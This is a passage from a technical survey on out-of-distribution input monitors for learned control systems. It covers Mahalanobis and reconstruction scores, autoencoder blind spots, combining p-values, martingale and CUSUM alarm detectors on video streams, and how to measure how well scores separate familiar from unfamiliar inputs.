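Mahalanobis distance gives directions with little variation in the training data as much influence as the others. In *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020) found that replacing plain distance with Mahalanobis distance on frozen image features raised the average AUROC from 0.829 to 0.967 at the best layer. They also found that the directions with little variance in normal images were crucial. Tax and Müller (2003) had already argued in *Feature Extraction for One-Class Classification* that low-variance directions are the most informative when only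 normal data are available.

*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) offers an explanation for classifiers. It found that OOD inputs varied more than in-distribution ones even along directions that contributed almost nothing to classification. A monitor that ignores these directions loses evidence, even though a classifier can ignore them without losing accuracy. However, *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) found that some image models needed only a few directions for good detection, while others needed most of them.

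Reconstruction errors also vary less in some directions than in others. In *MaRS*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026) train an autoencoder on the features of a frozen image network and keep the whole residual $r=z-\hat z$, the difference between a feature vector and its reconstruction. Their score is the squared Mahalanobis distance of this residual from zero, using the covariance of the in-distribution residuals. A small error therefore counts heavily in a direction where the autoencoder is normally accurate.

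On microscope images, Di Salvo and colleagues found more than 90% of the residual variance in fewer than a third of the directions. OOD inputs stood out more in the remaining directions, where their residual energy relative to in-distribution inputs was 1.64 times as large. Across five medical tests, Di Salvo and colleagues' new score raised the average AUROC from 0.816 to 0.860 with the same kind of autoencoder. This score is both a reconstruction error and a distance to a centre, so the choice of directions and weights matters more than which of the two it is called.

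### Points that an autoencoder rebuilds perfectly

The zero error at (12, 0) reflects a general property of linear autoencoders. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, prove that such a network rebuilds some points perfectly at any distance from the data. A short version of the proof, for data with mean zero, has four steps:

1. Write inputs as rows. Let the $d$ columns of a matrix $V$ be the directions of greatest variance, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, so that $V^\top V=I$.
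2. The encoder turns $x$ into the code $xV$, and the decoder turns a code $y$ into $yV^\top$.
3. Choose any code $c$ and let $a=cV^\top$. Its reconstruction is
$$aVV^\top=cV^\top VV^\top=cV^\top=a,$$
so its error is zero.
4. The distance from $a$ to any training input $x_i$ is at least $\lVert c-x_iV\rVert$, because projecting two points onto a plane cannot move them apart. The training codes all lie within some finite radius, so a long enough $c$ puts $a$ as far from all the training inputs as desired.

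This proves the result for PCA. A linear autoencoder may mix the $d$ numbers of the code, but at the optimum its decoder undoes the mixing, so the same calculation applies. Bias terms only account for a nonzero mean.

The proof shows that such points exist, but not that OOD inputs are likely to be among them. The perfectly rebuilt points form a $d$-dimensional plane in a much larger space, and an image of random noise would almost never lie near it. An exaggerated version of a familiar change is much more likely to lie near the plane. Pixel values have an upper limit, so a camera image can move only a limited distance along the plane, but many other measurements are less tightly limited.

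For nonlinear networks, Bouman and Heskes start with inputs that are all multiples of $(1, 1)$. A ReLU unit with a suitable bias is active for all these inputs, so the network acts like a linear one and also reconstructs $(1000, 1000)$ perfectly. With more complicated data, the network can still be linear beyond the edge of the data, because moving farther out may no longer switch any ReLU unit on or off.

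In tests on small two-dimensional datasets, autoencoders compressed each point to one number. After training on 100 points from a Gaussian, a ReLU autoencoder reconstructed a region well outside the data almost perfectly, with lower error than in much of the region the data occupied. When trained on two groups of points, it also reconstructed an area between them well. Sigmoid units prevented the low errors far from the data because they level off at both ends, but the sigmoid network still had a strip between the two groups where the error was lower than for many of the training points.

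The same problem appeared with images. Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional autoencoder with a two-number code on the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7. They decoded points from across the code space and passed the images back through the autoencoder. One image resembled none of the three digits but had a reconstruction error of 0.014, while the lowest error for any normal image was 8.47. A network trained on 0s and 1s produced a mixture of the two digits with an error of 0.022, compared with a minimum of 1.61 for normal images.

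These comparisons are severe because the decoder made the test images, which may therefore be unusually easy for it to reconstruct. A camera may never produce such an image. The failures also depended on the digits and the random starting weights, and some regions of low error disappeared after one pass through the training data and returned after the next. One such region, at the edge of the 1s, contained only legitimate, slanted 1s. The experiments show that an autoencoder can fail badly, but not how often it does.

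A developer can also use Bouman and Heskes's method to check a monitor before deployment, by decoding codes from outside the familiar range and inspecting the images with low reconstruction errors. For larger codes, where a grid search is impossible, they suggest searching by gradient descent. Finding a bad image proves that the monitor has a gap, though the search can miss gaps.

Adding a distance in the code catches (12, 0). Bouman and Heskes doubt that code distances always help, because an anomaly can have a code close to those of normal data. An encoder maps many inputs to the same code, such as (0, 0) and (0, 3). The reconstruction error still separates these two, because the decoder can rebuild only one of them. Both scores fail when an anomaly's code is close to familiar codes and the decoder also reproduces the anomaly, which can happen where two classes meet. Bouman and Heskes mapped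 reconstruction errors but did not score inputs by distance, so their doubt about the distance still needs testing.

### When the learned range is too wide or too narrow

Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, explain such failures through an autoencoder's learned range, the set of all outputs it can produce. The range can be so wide that it includes anomalies, or so narrow that it leaves out normal inputs.

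The first problem is called join blindness. Suppose the normal data lie on two lines in three-dimensional space, the $x_1$ axis and the $x_2$ axis. A linear autoencoder that rebuilds both lines perfectly rebuilds (5, 0, 0) and (0, 5, 0), so by linearity it also rebuilds their sum, (5, 5, 0), which lies on neither line. Every point in the plane containing the two axes therefore has zero error. Only a nonlinear autoencoder can rebuild the two lines and nothing else, but the usual training loss does not penalize it for rebuilding other points, because the loss measures error only on normal inputs.

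The opposite problem, meet preference, arises when a small code stores what all groups share and drops what is specific to each. Suppose a dataset has three equally large groups. Each group varies along a shared direction with a variance of 1 and along a direction of its own with a variance of 2. Over the whole dataset, each group's own direction has a variance of only 2/3, because two thirds of the inputs do not vary along it. A linear autoencoder with a code of one number therefore stores the shared direction, even though each group varies more along its own.

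Yamaç and colleagues prove this for groups whose separate directions are at right angles, so it is only a guide for nonlinear networks. They describe the effect as false alarms, because normal inputs get high errors. In a calibrated monitor, these errors raise the threshold, so the monitor misses OOD inputs instead.

They repeated the experiment with the digits 4, 5 and 7. Increasing the code from two numbers to nine raised the AUROC from 0.866 to 0.893, which suggests that the original range was too narrow. They then trained a second autoencoder on the codes of the first and compared the errors at the two stages. The digit 8 had a large error in the image but a small one in the code. The first autoencoder could already rebuild a 1, so the image error alone would often miss it. Its error in the code was large, and the second autoencoder tended to turn it into a 7.

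The second autoencoder did not help when it learned only to rebuild codes, because it could simply copy them. Yamaç and colleagues therefore add a training loss that they call push and pull. The program disturbs a normal input $s$ to get $\tilde s$ and passes $\tilde s$ through the autoencoder, which returns $\hat s$. With a distance function $d$ and a constant $\alpha$, the added loss is

$$d(\hat s,s)+\max\{0,\ \alpha\,d(\tilde s,s)-d(\hat s,\tilde s)\}.$$

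The first term pulls the output towards the clean input, and the second penalises outputs that stay too close to the disturbed input. These two terms, a second stage, masking and a sparsity penalty together raised the AUROC to 0.929. The method removes only the unwanted parts of the range that the disturbances cover, so a developer still has to guess roughly how OOD inputs will differ.

Such a guess can be badly wrong for blurred photographs. A VAE trained on sharp images rebuilt strongly blurred ones with about a ninth of the squared error it had on sharp ones, so a monitor that flags only high errors would miss most of them, as with the blurred lens in the last section. An operator could also flag unusually low errors, but would then have to split ε between high and low errors.

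### Running two charts together

Engineers in the chemical industry have long used both scores at once. In *Statistical Process Control of Multivariate Processes*, MacGregor and Kourti (1995) fit PCA to records of normal operation and keep the first $A$ directions. Let $t_i$ be a new measurement's coordinate in direction $i$ and $s_i^2$ the normal variance there. Let $y_j$ be the $j$-th measured value and $\hat y_j$ its reconstruction. They plot two statistics over time:

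$$T_A^2=\sum_{i=1}^{A}\frac{t_i^2}{s_i^2},\qquad Q=\sum_j(y_j-\hat y_j)^2 .$$

In the two-dimensional example, $T_A^2$ is $x_1^2/9$ and $Q$ is $x_2^2$. $T_A^2$ detects familiar variation that has become too large. Only $Q$ detects a new kind of event that moves the measurements off the plane of the kept directions.

MacGregor and Kourti prefer this pair to a $T^2$ over all directions, which is the Mahalanobis distance on the complete input. They argue that dividing by tiny variances lets negligible deviations set off alarms. Rippel and colleagues found the low-variance directions essential. These positions are compatible because a low-variance direction can contain useful evidence or only measurement noise, and the training data alone do not show which. Calibration prevents the noise from adding false alarms, but the noise still hides real anomalies.

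Recent work still uses the two statistics together. *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (2025) describes their charts as complementary and most efficient when combined. *OperAItor* (2026), a framework in which AI agents respond to faults in a simulated chemical plant, fits PCA to 3,040 samples of normal operation. It confirms a fault when at least one of the two statistics exceeds its threshold for three samples in a row.

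### Combining p-values

Two charts, each with a 1% false alarm rate, can together reach a rate of almost 2%. *Statistical Process Monitoring of Isolated and Persistent Defects in Complex Geometrical Shapes* (2023) uses two standard corrections to keep the overall rate at a chosen ε. The Bonferroni correction gives each chart a rate of ε/2, while the Šidák correction assumes that the charts are independent and gives each one $1-\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}$. For ε = 1%, the Šidák rate is 0.501% instead of 0.5%, so assuming independence barely raises the rate allowed for each chart.

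With conformal p-values $p_1$ and $p_2$ from the two scores, the Bonferroni rule amounts to doubling the smaller one:

$$p=\min\{1,\ 2\min(p_1,p_2)\}.$$

The monitor raises an alarm only if $p_1$ or $p_2$ is at most ε/2. For an in-distribution input, each of these has a probability of at most ε/2, so the probability of an alarm is at most ε, however strongly the two scores depend on each other. Both scores can therefore use the same calibration set. With $n$ calibration scores of each kind, the smallest possible combined p-value is $2/(n+1)$, so a threshold of 0.01 requires $n$ to be at least 199.

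Fisher's method, the combination test from the last section, rewards agreement instead. For two independent p-values, the combined value is $p_1p_2(1-\ln(p_1p_2))$:

| $p_1$ | $p_2$ | Twice the smaller | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.6 | 0.008 | 0.017 |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.007 |

At ε = 0.01, only the first rule raises an alarm for the top row, and only Fisher's method does for the bottom row. Doubling the smaller p-value is the safer default because Fisher's method requires independence, which two scores of the same image rarely have. If the scores always gave identical p-values, the false alarm rate of Fisher's method would be 3.6% instead of 1%.

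### Combining the scores before calibration

A developer can also merge the two scores into one and calibrate the result. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) described an early way to merge them for autoencoders in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*. They divided the Mahalanobis distance in the code and the reconstruction error by their respective standard deviations on held-out normal data, then added the results. A monitor would need data outside the calibration set to estimate these standard deviations.

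They trained each autoencoder on one handwritten digit and treated the other nine as OOD. In their main comparison, the combined score had a higher AUROC than reconstruction error alone for eight of the ten digits. The AUROC rose from 0.861 to 0.912 for the digit 3, but fell slightly for 1 and sharply for 5, from 0.920 to 0.802.

That sharp fall came from a code of only two numbers. With 32 numbers, adding the distance raised the AUROC for the digit 5 from 0.807 to 0.944. A larger code moves more of the variation from the reconstruction error into the code, where the distance can detect it. With 798 numbers, however, the combined score was again worse than the error alone (0.635 against 0.731), possibly because the covariance is hard to estimate in so many dimensions. The code size and the combination therefore have to be chosen together.

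The two-dimensional example shows what combining scores costs. Suppose OOD inputs vary as much as familiar ones, but their mean has shifted by two standard deviations along $x_1$, along $x_2$ or along both. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the methods catch these shares of them:

| Method | Shift in $x_1$ | Shift in $x_2$ | Shift in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in the code | 28% | 1% | 28% |
| Reconstruction error | 1% | 28% | 28% |
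| Twice the smaller p-value | 21% | 21% | 38% |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 20% | 20% | 49% |

When inputs shift in one direction, the score sensitive to that direction catches 28% of them alone, while the other catches 1%, no more than its false alarm rate. Using both scores catches about 21% whichever direction shifts. That is about 7 points less than the better score alone and 20 more than the worse one, which is a reasonable trade-off. When both directions shift, the Mahalanobis distance does better than the pair because it adds up moderate evidence from each.

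A developer who expects mostly one kind of shift can divide the false alarm rate unequally. Giving 0.8% to the distance and 0.2% to the error catches 26% of the shifts in $x_1$ and 14% of those in $x_2$. The developer has to fix the split before looking at the new input's scores. Adding many more scores is less attractive, because with ten independent scores at 0.1% each, the share caught falls to about 11% if only one responds to the shift.

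Two scores with similar overall results may still be worth combining, because they may catch different anomalies. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in NSL-KDD Using β-VAE* (2026) found that distance in the code and reconstruction error gave comparable results on network traffic, but this does not show whether they caught the same attacks. A developer with some test anomalies can count how many each score catches that the other misses. If one score adds almost none, running it only makes the threshold stricter for the other.

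No rule for combining the two scores can detect an input in the empty region midway between two groups if both scores are low there. The developer first has to replace the distance to the overall centre with distances to class centres or a density estimate, and can then combine that score with the reconstruction error.

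## Turning scores into alarms on a stream of inputs

At 20 frames a second and a threshold of 0.05, a perfectly calibrated monitor raises one false alarm a second on average. In the braking experiment, that is about seven false alarms before the car stops. The strictest threshold possible with 2,040 calibration scores, 1/2,041, still gives about 35 false alarms an hour. Reducing this to one an hour would require a threshold of 1/72,000 and at least 71,999 calibration scores, and at that threshold the monitor would miss all but the most extreme OOD frames.

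One low p-value is weak evidence, but conditions such as heavy rain last for many frames. A monitor can therefore combine several p-values and raise an alarm only when many of them are low.

### Betting against the p-values

A martingale test combines p-values by multiplication. Fedorova, Gammerman and colleagues (2012), in *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line*, compare the running product to the capital of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets that the next p-value will be small. Each p-value $p$ multiplies the capital by $\kappa p^{\kappa-1}$, where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how aggressive the bet is. After $n$ p-values the capital is

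$$M_n^{\kappa}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\kappa\,p_i^{\kappa-1},$$

which is called the power martingale. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it.

If a p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the multiplier averages exactly 1. With independent p-values of this kind the game is fair, and the expected capital stays at 1. Now suppose the gambler stops as soon as the capital reaches some level $C$. The expected capital is still at most 1, but it is also at least $C$ times the probability of ever reaching $C$. Therefore

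$$P(\text{the capital ever reaches } C)\le \frac{1}{C}.$$

By Ville's inequality, an alarm level of 100 keeps the probability of any false alarm at or below 1%, however long the monitor runs.

The best κ depends on the p-values. For ten p-values of 0.01, the capital grows to 35 with κ = 0.9, to about 10 million with κ = 0.5 and to about 1 billion with κ = 0.22. The simple mixture martingale avoids the choice by averaging over all values of κ:

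$$M=\int_0^1\prod_{k=1}^{N}\kappa\,p_k^{\kappa-1}\,d\kappa=\int_0^1\kappa^{N}e^{(1-\kappa)H}\,d\kappa,\qquad H=-\sum_{k=1}^{N}\ln p_k .$$

For ten p-values it gives:

| Ten p-values | Mixture |
|---|---|
| All 0.01 | 180,000,000 |
| All 0.5 | 0.2 |
| One of 1/2,041 and nine of 0.5 | 0.85 |
| One of 0 and nine of 0.5 | infinite |

The last two rows show why the new input belongs in the count, which prevents even the most extreme frame from raising an alarm alone. The formula that Cai and Koutsoukos print leaves the new input out, so such a frame has a p-value of 0 and makes the product infinite. Their 108 in-distribution braking runs contain roughly 15,000 frames, so we would expect about seven zeros even with perfect calibration. They report far fewer false alarms, so their program probably avoided zeros somehow. *Testing exchangeability with martingale for change-point detection* (2018)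 identifies the unbounded multiplier as a weakness of these products and proposes a martingale that adds its bets instead.

Fedorova and colleagues tried the mixture with a nearest-neighbour score on 9,298 handwritten digits from postal codes. The final value was about 0.01 when the digits were in random order. It was 20 billion in the original order, where 7,291 training digits are followed by 2,007 test digits, because the two groups differ slightly.

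The mixture grows only when many p-values are small, so it would miss the slightly blurred lens from the section on calibration, which pushes p-values towards 1. The plug-in martingale of Fedorova and colleagues estimates the distribution of the earlier p-values and bets on whichever values have been common, so it can also detect that change.

A long quiet period also delays alarms. With κ = 0.5 and ordinary frames, the capital typically shrinks by about 18% a frame, which leaves about two trillionths of the starting capital after seven seconds. The gambler must win back the lost capital before an alarm is possible. The mixture loses much less, but it also reacts slowly because most of its remaining capital is in very cautious bets. Practical detectors therefore discard old evidence.

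### A cumulative sum for the VAE, a sliding window for Deep SVDD

A VAE can produce many scores from one frame, while Deep SVDD produces only one. Cai and Koutsoukos therefore use the mixture differently for each. Their VAE detector combines reconstructions within a frame and then adds up the evidence over time:

1. Encode the new frame, draw $N$ codes and decode each one.
2. Compute the squared error of each reconstruction and turn it into a p-value.
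3. Combine the $N$ p-values into the mixture $M_t$.
4. Update the running sum $S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+\ln M_t-\delta)$, which starts at 0.
5. Raise an alarm if $S_t>\tau$, then reset the sum to 0.

Steps 4 and 5 are the cumulative-sum procedure, or CUSUM. It subtracts the constant δ at every frame, which keeps the sum near zero on ordinary frames. The printed algorithm adds $M_t$ itself, but the experiments use its logarithm because $M_t$ can become very large.

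One of their settings is $N=10$, δ = 6 and τ = 156. If all ten p-values are 0.5, $\ln M_t$ is about −1.6 and the sum stays at 0. If all ten are 0.01, $\ln M_t$ is 19, so each frame adds 19 − 6 = 13 to the sum and the alarm comes at the twelfth frame, after 0.6 seconds. If the count behind each p-value includes the new input, a frame can add at most about 38, so even the most extreme images need five frames to raise an alarm.

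The Deep SVDD detector combines the latest $N$ frames instead:

1. Compute the new frame's squared distance to the centre and its p-value.
2. Add this p-value to the window and drop the oldest one.
3. Combine the $N$ p-values in the window into $M_t$.
4. Raise an alarm if $\ln M_t>\tau$.

The window starts with random p-values because there are no earlier frames. Suppose the window holds ten frames, τ = 14, and the p-values drop from 0.5 to 0.01. $\ln M_t$ is 13.3 after eight low p-values and 16.1 after nine, so the alarm comes at the ninth low p-value. This detector needs no running sum because the window already covers half a second. An unusual frame also stops affecting the detector after ten frames, when it leaves the window.

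Discarding old evidence weakens the guarantee even if every p-value is independent and uniform. Ville's inequality applies to evidence accumulated from a single starting point, but each new window starts again. The probability that a given window reaches $C$ is at most $1/C$, so at 20 frames a second, a level of 100 could still allow a false alarm every five seconds on average. Window detectors therefore need much higher levels.

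### Why the p-values are not independent

In 2020, Cai and Koutsoukos argued that the VAE's reconstructions of a frame are exchangeable, so their p-values are independent and uniform. In the 2022 version, they state the opposite. The codes come from a distribution that depends on the frame, so the reconstructions do not have the same distribution as the calibration data.

The correction matters because all ten reconstructions come from the same frame, so their errors are not independent. If the frame shows a road sign that the VAE reconstructs poorly, all ten errors are high. In the extreme case, the ten p-values are identical, and an ordinary frame reaches a mixture value of 1,000 whenever that p-value is below about 0.056. This happens for about 5.6% of ordinary frames, compared with at most 0.1% if the p-values were independent. Using ten reconstructions does still reduce the noise from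 random codes.

For Deep SVDD, the 2020 paper acknowledges that consecutive frames are dependent and that a martingale without a window would keep growing even on in-distribution video. It assumes instead that the frames in a short window are exchangeable. This assumption is too weak, because the guarantee also needs the frames to be exchangeable with the calibration images. For example, ten copies of one frame are exchangeable with each other, since reordering them changes nothing, but their p-values are identical.

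The 2022 paper bases the window length on autocorrelation, the correlation between scores a given number of frames apart. In the braking runs, its average size fell below 0.1 for frames more than nine apart, and Cai and Koutsoukos used this to justify a window of ten. But frames in a window of ten are at most nine apart, so the scores of every pair can still be substantially correlated. The measurement supports using every tenth frame rather than ten consecutive frames.

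Low autocorrelation within a drive also does not rule out the clumping by drive described in the section on calibration.

The experiments also show that the bound fails. In one setting, the window holds 15 frames and the alarm level for $\ln M_t$ is 13. If the p-values were independent and uniform, the expected number of frames above that level would be at most 0.03 among the roughly 15,000 in-distribution frames, but two of the 108 runs had false alarms. Dependence between frames is the likely cause, although zero p-values may have contributed.

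Overlapping data can make scores dependent even when the original measurements are independent. *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) shows that scores from overlapping windows of length $g$ can depend on each other up to $g-1$ steps apart. Scores from the Deep SVDD mixture can also depend on each other, because successive windows of ten frames share nine. An alarm at one frame is therefore likely to continue at the next, and counting both would exaggerate the evidence.

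*The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how badly overlap can affect a martingale test. The forecasts cover 96 time steps, so the data used to score two successive forecasts share 95 of 96 values. In a simulation with no change to detect, an alarm level of 20 should give at most 3 false alarms in 60 runs on average. Alarms occurred in 2 or 3 runs when each score used fresh data, but in 58 or 59 when the data overlapped. Using only forecasts 96 steps apart restored the guarantee in the simulation, and on real data it cut the share of runs with an alarm from about 65% to about 4%.

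Spacing out the frames is too slow for emergency braking, because ten frames taken ten apart span 91 frames, or about 4.5 seconds of a seven-second run. It suits slower problems better, such as a lens that gets dirtier over several days.

### Setting the alarm level from recorded drives

Since the theoretical bound does not apply, developers have to set the alarm level from data. Cai and Koutsoukos searched for values of τ and δ that gave few false alarms and an average delay below 25 frames. They appear to have used the same 200 runs for the search and the reported results, which would make the results somewhat optimistic. They also note that a developer without OOD recordings can tune the detector on in-distribution data alone.

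One way to do this is to apply the ranking argument from calibration to whole drives instead of frames. The developer runs the complete detector on 99 in-distribution drives that supplied no training or calibration images, and records the highest value of $S_t$ or $\ln M_t$ in each. If the alarm level is the highest of these 99 values, a new in-distribution drive has at most a 1% chance of raising a false alarm. This requires the drives to be exchangeable, but the frames within a drive can depend on each other in any way. However, the method needs many drives, and the developer must fix $N$ and δ beforehand or tune them on other drives.

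Running the detector on clean data is worthwhile even when its theory looks sound. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested a mixture martingale that monitored forecasts of quantities such as electricity use, traffic and weather. On independent synthetic scores, it raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. On real data with no added faults, it raised alarms in all 135 runs, although the nominal 5% level would allow false alarms in only about seven. Some of these alarms may have been correct, because the real data may contain genuine changes. But it also raised alarms in all 60 runs on synthetic data without drift when the scores came from the program's own forecast corrections. CUSUM-type detectors applied to the same real p-values also raised alarms in all 135 runs, so changing the detector did not solve the problem.

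A developer can make a similar comparison by replaying in-distribution drives in their recorded order and then with all their frames shuffled together. If only the recorded order produces many alarms, the cause is probably dependence between frames. If both orders do, the calibration is probably wrong.

### Newer tests for reused calibration data, dependence and drift

The classical martingale avoids one further problem by adding every new example to the pool that it ranks against. An input monitor normally keeps its calibration set fixed, which makes the p-values dependent even if the frames are independent. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, derive the exact form of this dependence. With $n$ calibration scores there are $n+1$ possible ranks. If rank $j$ has occurred $N_j$ times in the first $t-1$ frames, its probability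 at frame $t$ is

$$\frac{1+N_j}{n+t}.$$

With nine calibration scores, the first frame has a 1/10 chance of scoring above all nine. If it does, the second frame's chance of also scoring above all nine rises to 2/11, because the first result makes it more likely that the calibration set lacks high scores. Kuang and Xia bet against these corrected probabilities, which restores the bound on the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Adding each new frame to the calibration set would also restore the bound, but after a change in the inputs the set would fill with OOD frames and make later ones look normal.

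*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) also keeps the calibration set fixed, but penalizes each bet for the uncertainty in that set. With 2,040 scores and 95% confidence, one standard formula gives a penalty of 0.03, so a bet gains capital only if the p-values average more than 0.03 away from 0.5. To handle long periods before a change, the method divides the initial capital among many gamblers who start at different times, so one who starts just after the change has not yet lost anything. In tests with a change after 4,000 to 8,000 normal inputs, the method detected the change two to five times faster than earlier martingale methods. It bounds the probability of ever raising a false alarm, whereas classical CUSUM theory controls only the average time until one occurs.

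Both methods assume that the scores before the change are independent, so neither solves the problem with video. *Online detection of distributional changes for time series in metric spaces* (2026) allows dependence over time, but its false alarm control is asymptotic, becoming exact only as the amount of data grows. A seven-second braking run provides little data for such an approximation.

*Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) uses a different approach for a robot's position estimates. A martingale remains valid on dependent data if each bet is fair given everything observed so far. A camera monitor would therefore have to predict the distribution of the next score from the previous ones and bet only against that prediction. Ordinary similarity between frames would no longer count as evidence, but the guarantee would depend on a correct prediction model.

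Some drift is harmless. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital sepsis model whose patients become younger on average. The model may still work well if its training data contain many young patients. The method reweights the calibration data to match mild changes in the inputs and raises an alarm when reweighting is no longer enough. A second martingale monitors the inputs alone. If the main test raises an alarm but the inputs have not changed, this suggests that the relation between inputs and correct answers has changed. Detecting this requires the correct answers, which a braking car does not have while driving. Later versions of the paper add an assumption missing from the original theory.

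### Running time

The Deep SVDD detector takes about 2.4 ms per frame, regardless of window length. The mixture depends on the p-values only through the sum $H$, so the program can update $H$ by adding the newest term and subtracting the oldest. The VAE detector must decode every reconstruction, and each takes roughly 3 ms.

With twenty reconstructions, the VAE detector takes 65 ms per frame and falls about 15 ms further behind with each frame. Unless it skipped frames, it would be two seconds late by the end of a seven-second run. The time grows almost in proportion to the number of reconstructions, which suggests that the program decodes them one after another, so decoding them together might be faster. Weighting the errors with I-GOS raises the time for ten reconstructions to 36 ms, which is still less than the roughly 50 ms between frames.

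Within those limits, computing time matters less than the time needed to collect evidence. In the examples above, both detectors needed about half a second of low p-values before an alarm. Switching from five reconstructions to Deep SVDD saves only 13 ms a frame, though it leaves more of the processor free for other tasks.

### What an alarm means

Even a correct OOD alarm does not mean that the system is about to fail. Cai and Koutsoukos also tested a self-driving controller on roads with painted black lines designed to mislead it. Their detectors correctly raised an alarm in all 105 runs with such lines, but the car crashed in only 69 of them.

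Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, tested a small network that balances a pole on a moving cart, changing the gravity and the pole's length and mass. Many of these settings produced movements that would have been very unlikely in training, but the network still kept the pole within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within its limits. Changes in mass did little harm on average, while stronger gravity made failures more common. An OOD monitor alone could not have distinguished the safe cases from the failures.

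They therefore predict the failure itself. Their monitor forecasts a vehicle's path over the next five steps and raises an alarm if the predicted distance to an obstacle, minus an allowance for error, is too small. The allowance grows when forecasts are too optimistic and shrinks otherwise. With a target error rate of 10%, each error moves the setting that controls the allowance nine times as far as each success moves it back, so the two balance when one forecast in ten is wrong. This keeps the long-run average error rate near the target, even on OOD data. It does not guarantee the error rate at any particular moment, and errors may cluster just after conditions change.

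The method also assumes that the monitor knows the exact positions of the vehicle and the obstacles. But in the braking experiment, the network estimates the distance to the car ahead and may get it wrong. A failure monitor that relied on that estimate could be wrong at the same time as the controller, whereas an input monitor does not use it. A car with a separate distance sensor, such as radar, could run both monitors.

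The response to an alarm needs testing too. In the experiments by Han and Qu, an alarm reset part of the program that corrected the forecasts. During one difficult episode in the weather data, repeated alarms made the error about twelve times as large as without the monitor. A developer can check whether a car's response to alarms does harm by deliberately triggering them on ordinary drives. If the car brakes so hard that a following car might hit it, the alarm level has to be much stricter than if it only slows gently.

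## How well each score separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs in experiments

Experimenters compare a distance score with a reconstruction score by computing both on in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs and measuring how well each score separates the two groups. They use several measures of separation, and which score is better can depend on the measure.

### How to measure separation

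The overlap of two score distributions is the area that their histograms share. Suppose 60%, 30% and 10% of in-distribution inputs have low, medium and high scores, compared with 10%, 20% and 70% of OOD inputs. The overlap is the sum of the smaller share at each level, 10% + 20% + 10% = 40%. This is also the lowest possible sum of the two error rates, which a monitor reaches by flagging only high scores, with 10% false alarms and 30% misses. Like the p-values, the true overlap stays the same when the scores are squared. The overlap does not depend on which group scores higher. If every OOD input scored lower than every in-distribution input, the overlap would be zero, but a monitor that flags high scores would miss every OOD input.

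The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does take the direction into account. With in-distribution scores of 1, 2 and 4 and OOD scores of 3 and 5, the OOD input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest.

A developer who has already chosen ε can measure the share of OOD inputs detected at that level, which is the share with a p-value of at most ε. Research papers often report the false alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the OOD inputs instead. That threshold depends on the OOD inputs in the test, so a developer cannot set it in advance for inputs nobody has seen.

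For video, it makes more sense to count whole runs with false alarms or missed detections, and to measure the delay between the start of the unusual conditions and the alarm. The delay means little without the false alarm count, because lowering the alarm threshold can shorten the delay.

### What a high AUROC can hide

Two scores with the same AUROC can detect very different shares of OOD inputs at a given false alarm rate, as an invented example shows. Score A puts 90% of OOD inputs above every in-distribution input and the other 10% below every one. Score B gives every OOD input the same value, and exactly 10% of in-distribution inputs score higher. Both have an AUROC of 0.9. At ε = 0.01, A catches 90% of the OOD inputs and B catches none. Catching 95% with A requires a threshold so low that every in-distribution input raises an alarm, while B can do it with a false alarm rate of only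 10%. B is therefore better by the false alarm rate at 95% detection, but A is much better for a monitor with a strict ε.

Most real scores are less extreme. If both groups of scores follow bell curves of equal width, perhaps after taking logarithms, the AUROC determines the other measures:

| AUROC | Overlap | Caught at ε = 5% | Caught at ε = 1% | Caught at ε = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 55% | 32% | 13% | 3% |
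| 0.90 | 36% | 57% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 24% | 75% | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 10% | 95% | 83% | 58% |

Even among these well-behaved scores, one with an AUROC of 0.95 misses half of the OOD inputs at a 1% false alarm rate. Scores with other distributions can do much better or worse. In a simulation by Hennhöfer and Preisach, one score with an AUROC of 0.9 detected about half of the anomalies and another detected almost none.

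The choice of measure matters less when ranking many methods by their average performance. Škvára, Franců and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Anomaly Detectors*, tested 26 detectors on 46 datasets and found that the methods compared in much the same way, with no significant difference, when the results were recomputed as the share of anomalies caught at a 5% false alarm rate. But 5% is a lenient rate, and an average over 46 datasets is weak evidence of how one monitor will perform at 0.1%.

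### Correcting the AUROC for a small test set

A measured AUROC also depends on which in-distribution inputs are in the test set. If the set contains unusually few high scores, the measured false alarm rates are too low and the AUROC is too high. Novello and colleagues correct for this with the same bounds they use to adjust p-values for a calibration set that is unrepresentative by chance. They replace the false alarm rate at every threshold with an upper bound, chosen so that all the bounds hold at once with probability 1 − δ. The area under the resulting ROC curve is the conformal AUROC.

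The simplest bound of this kind adds the same amount to every false alarm rate:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

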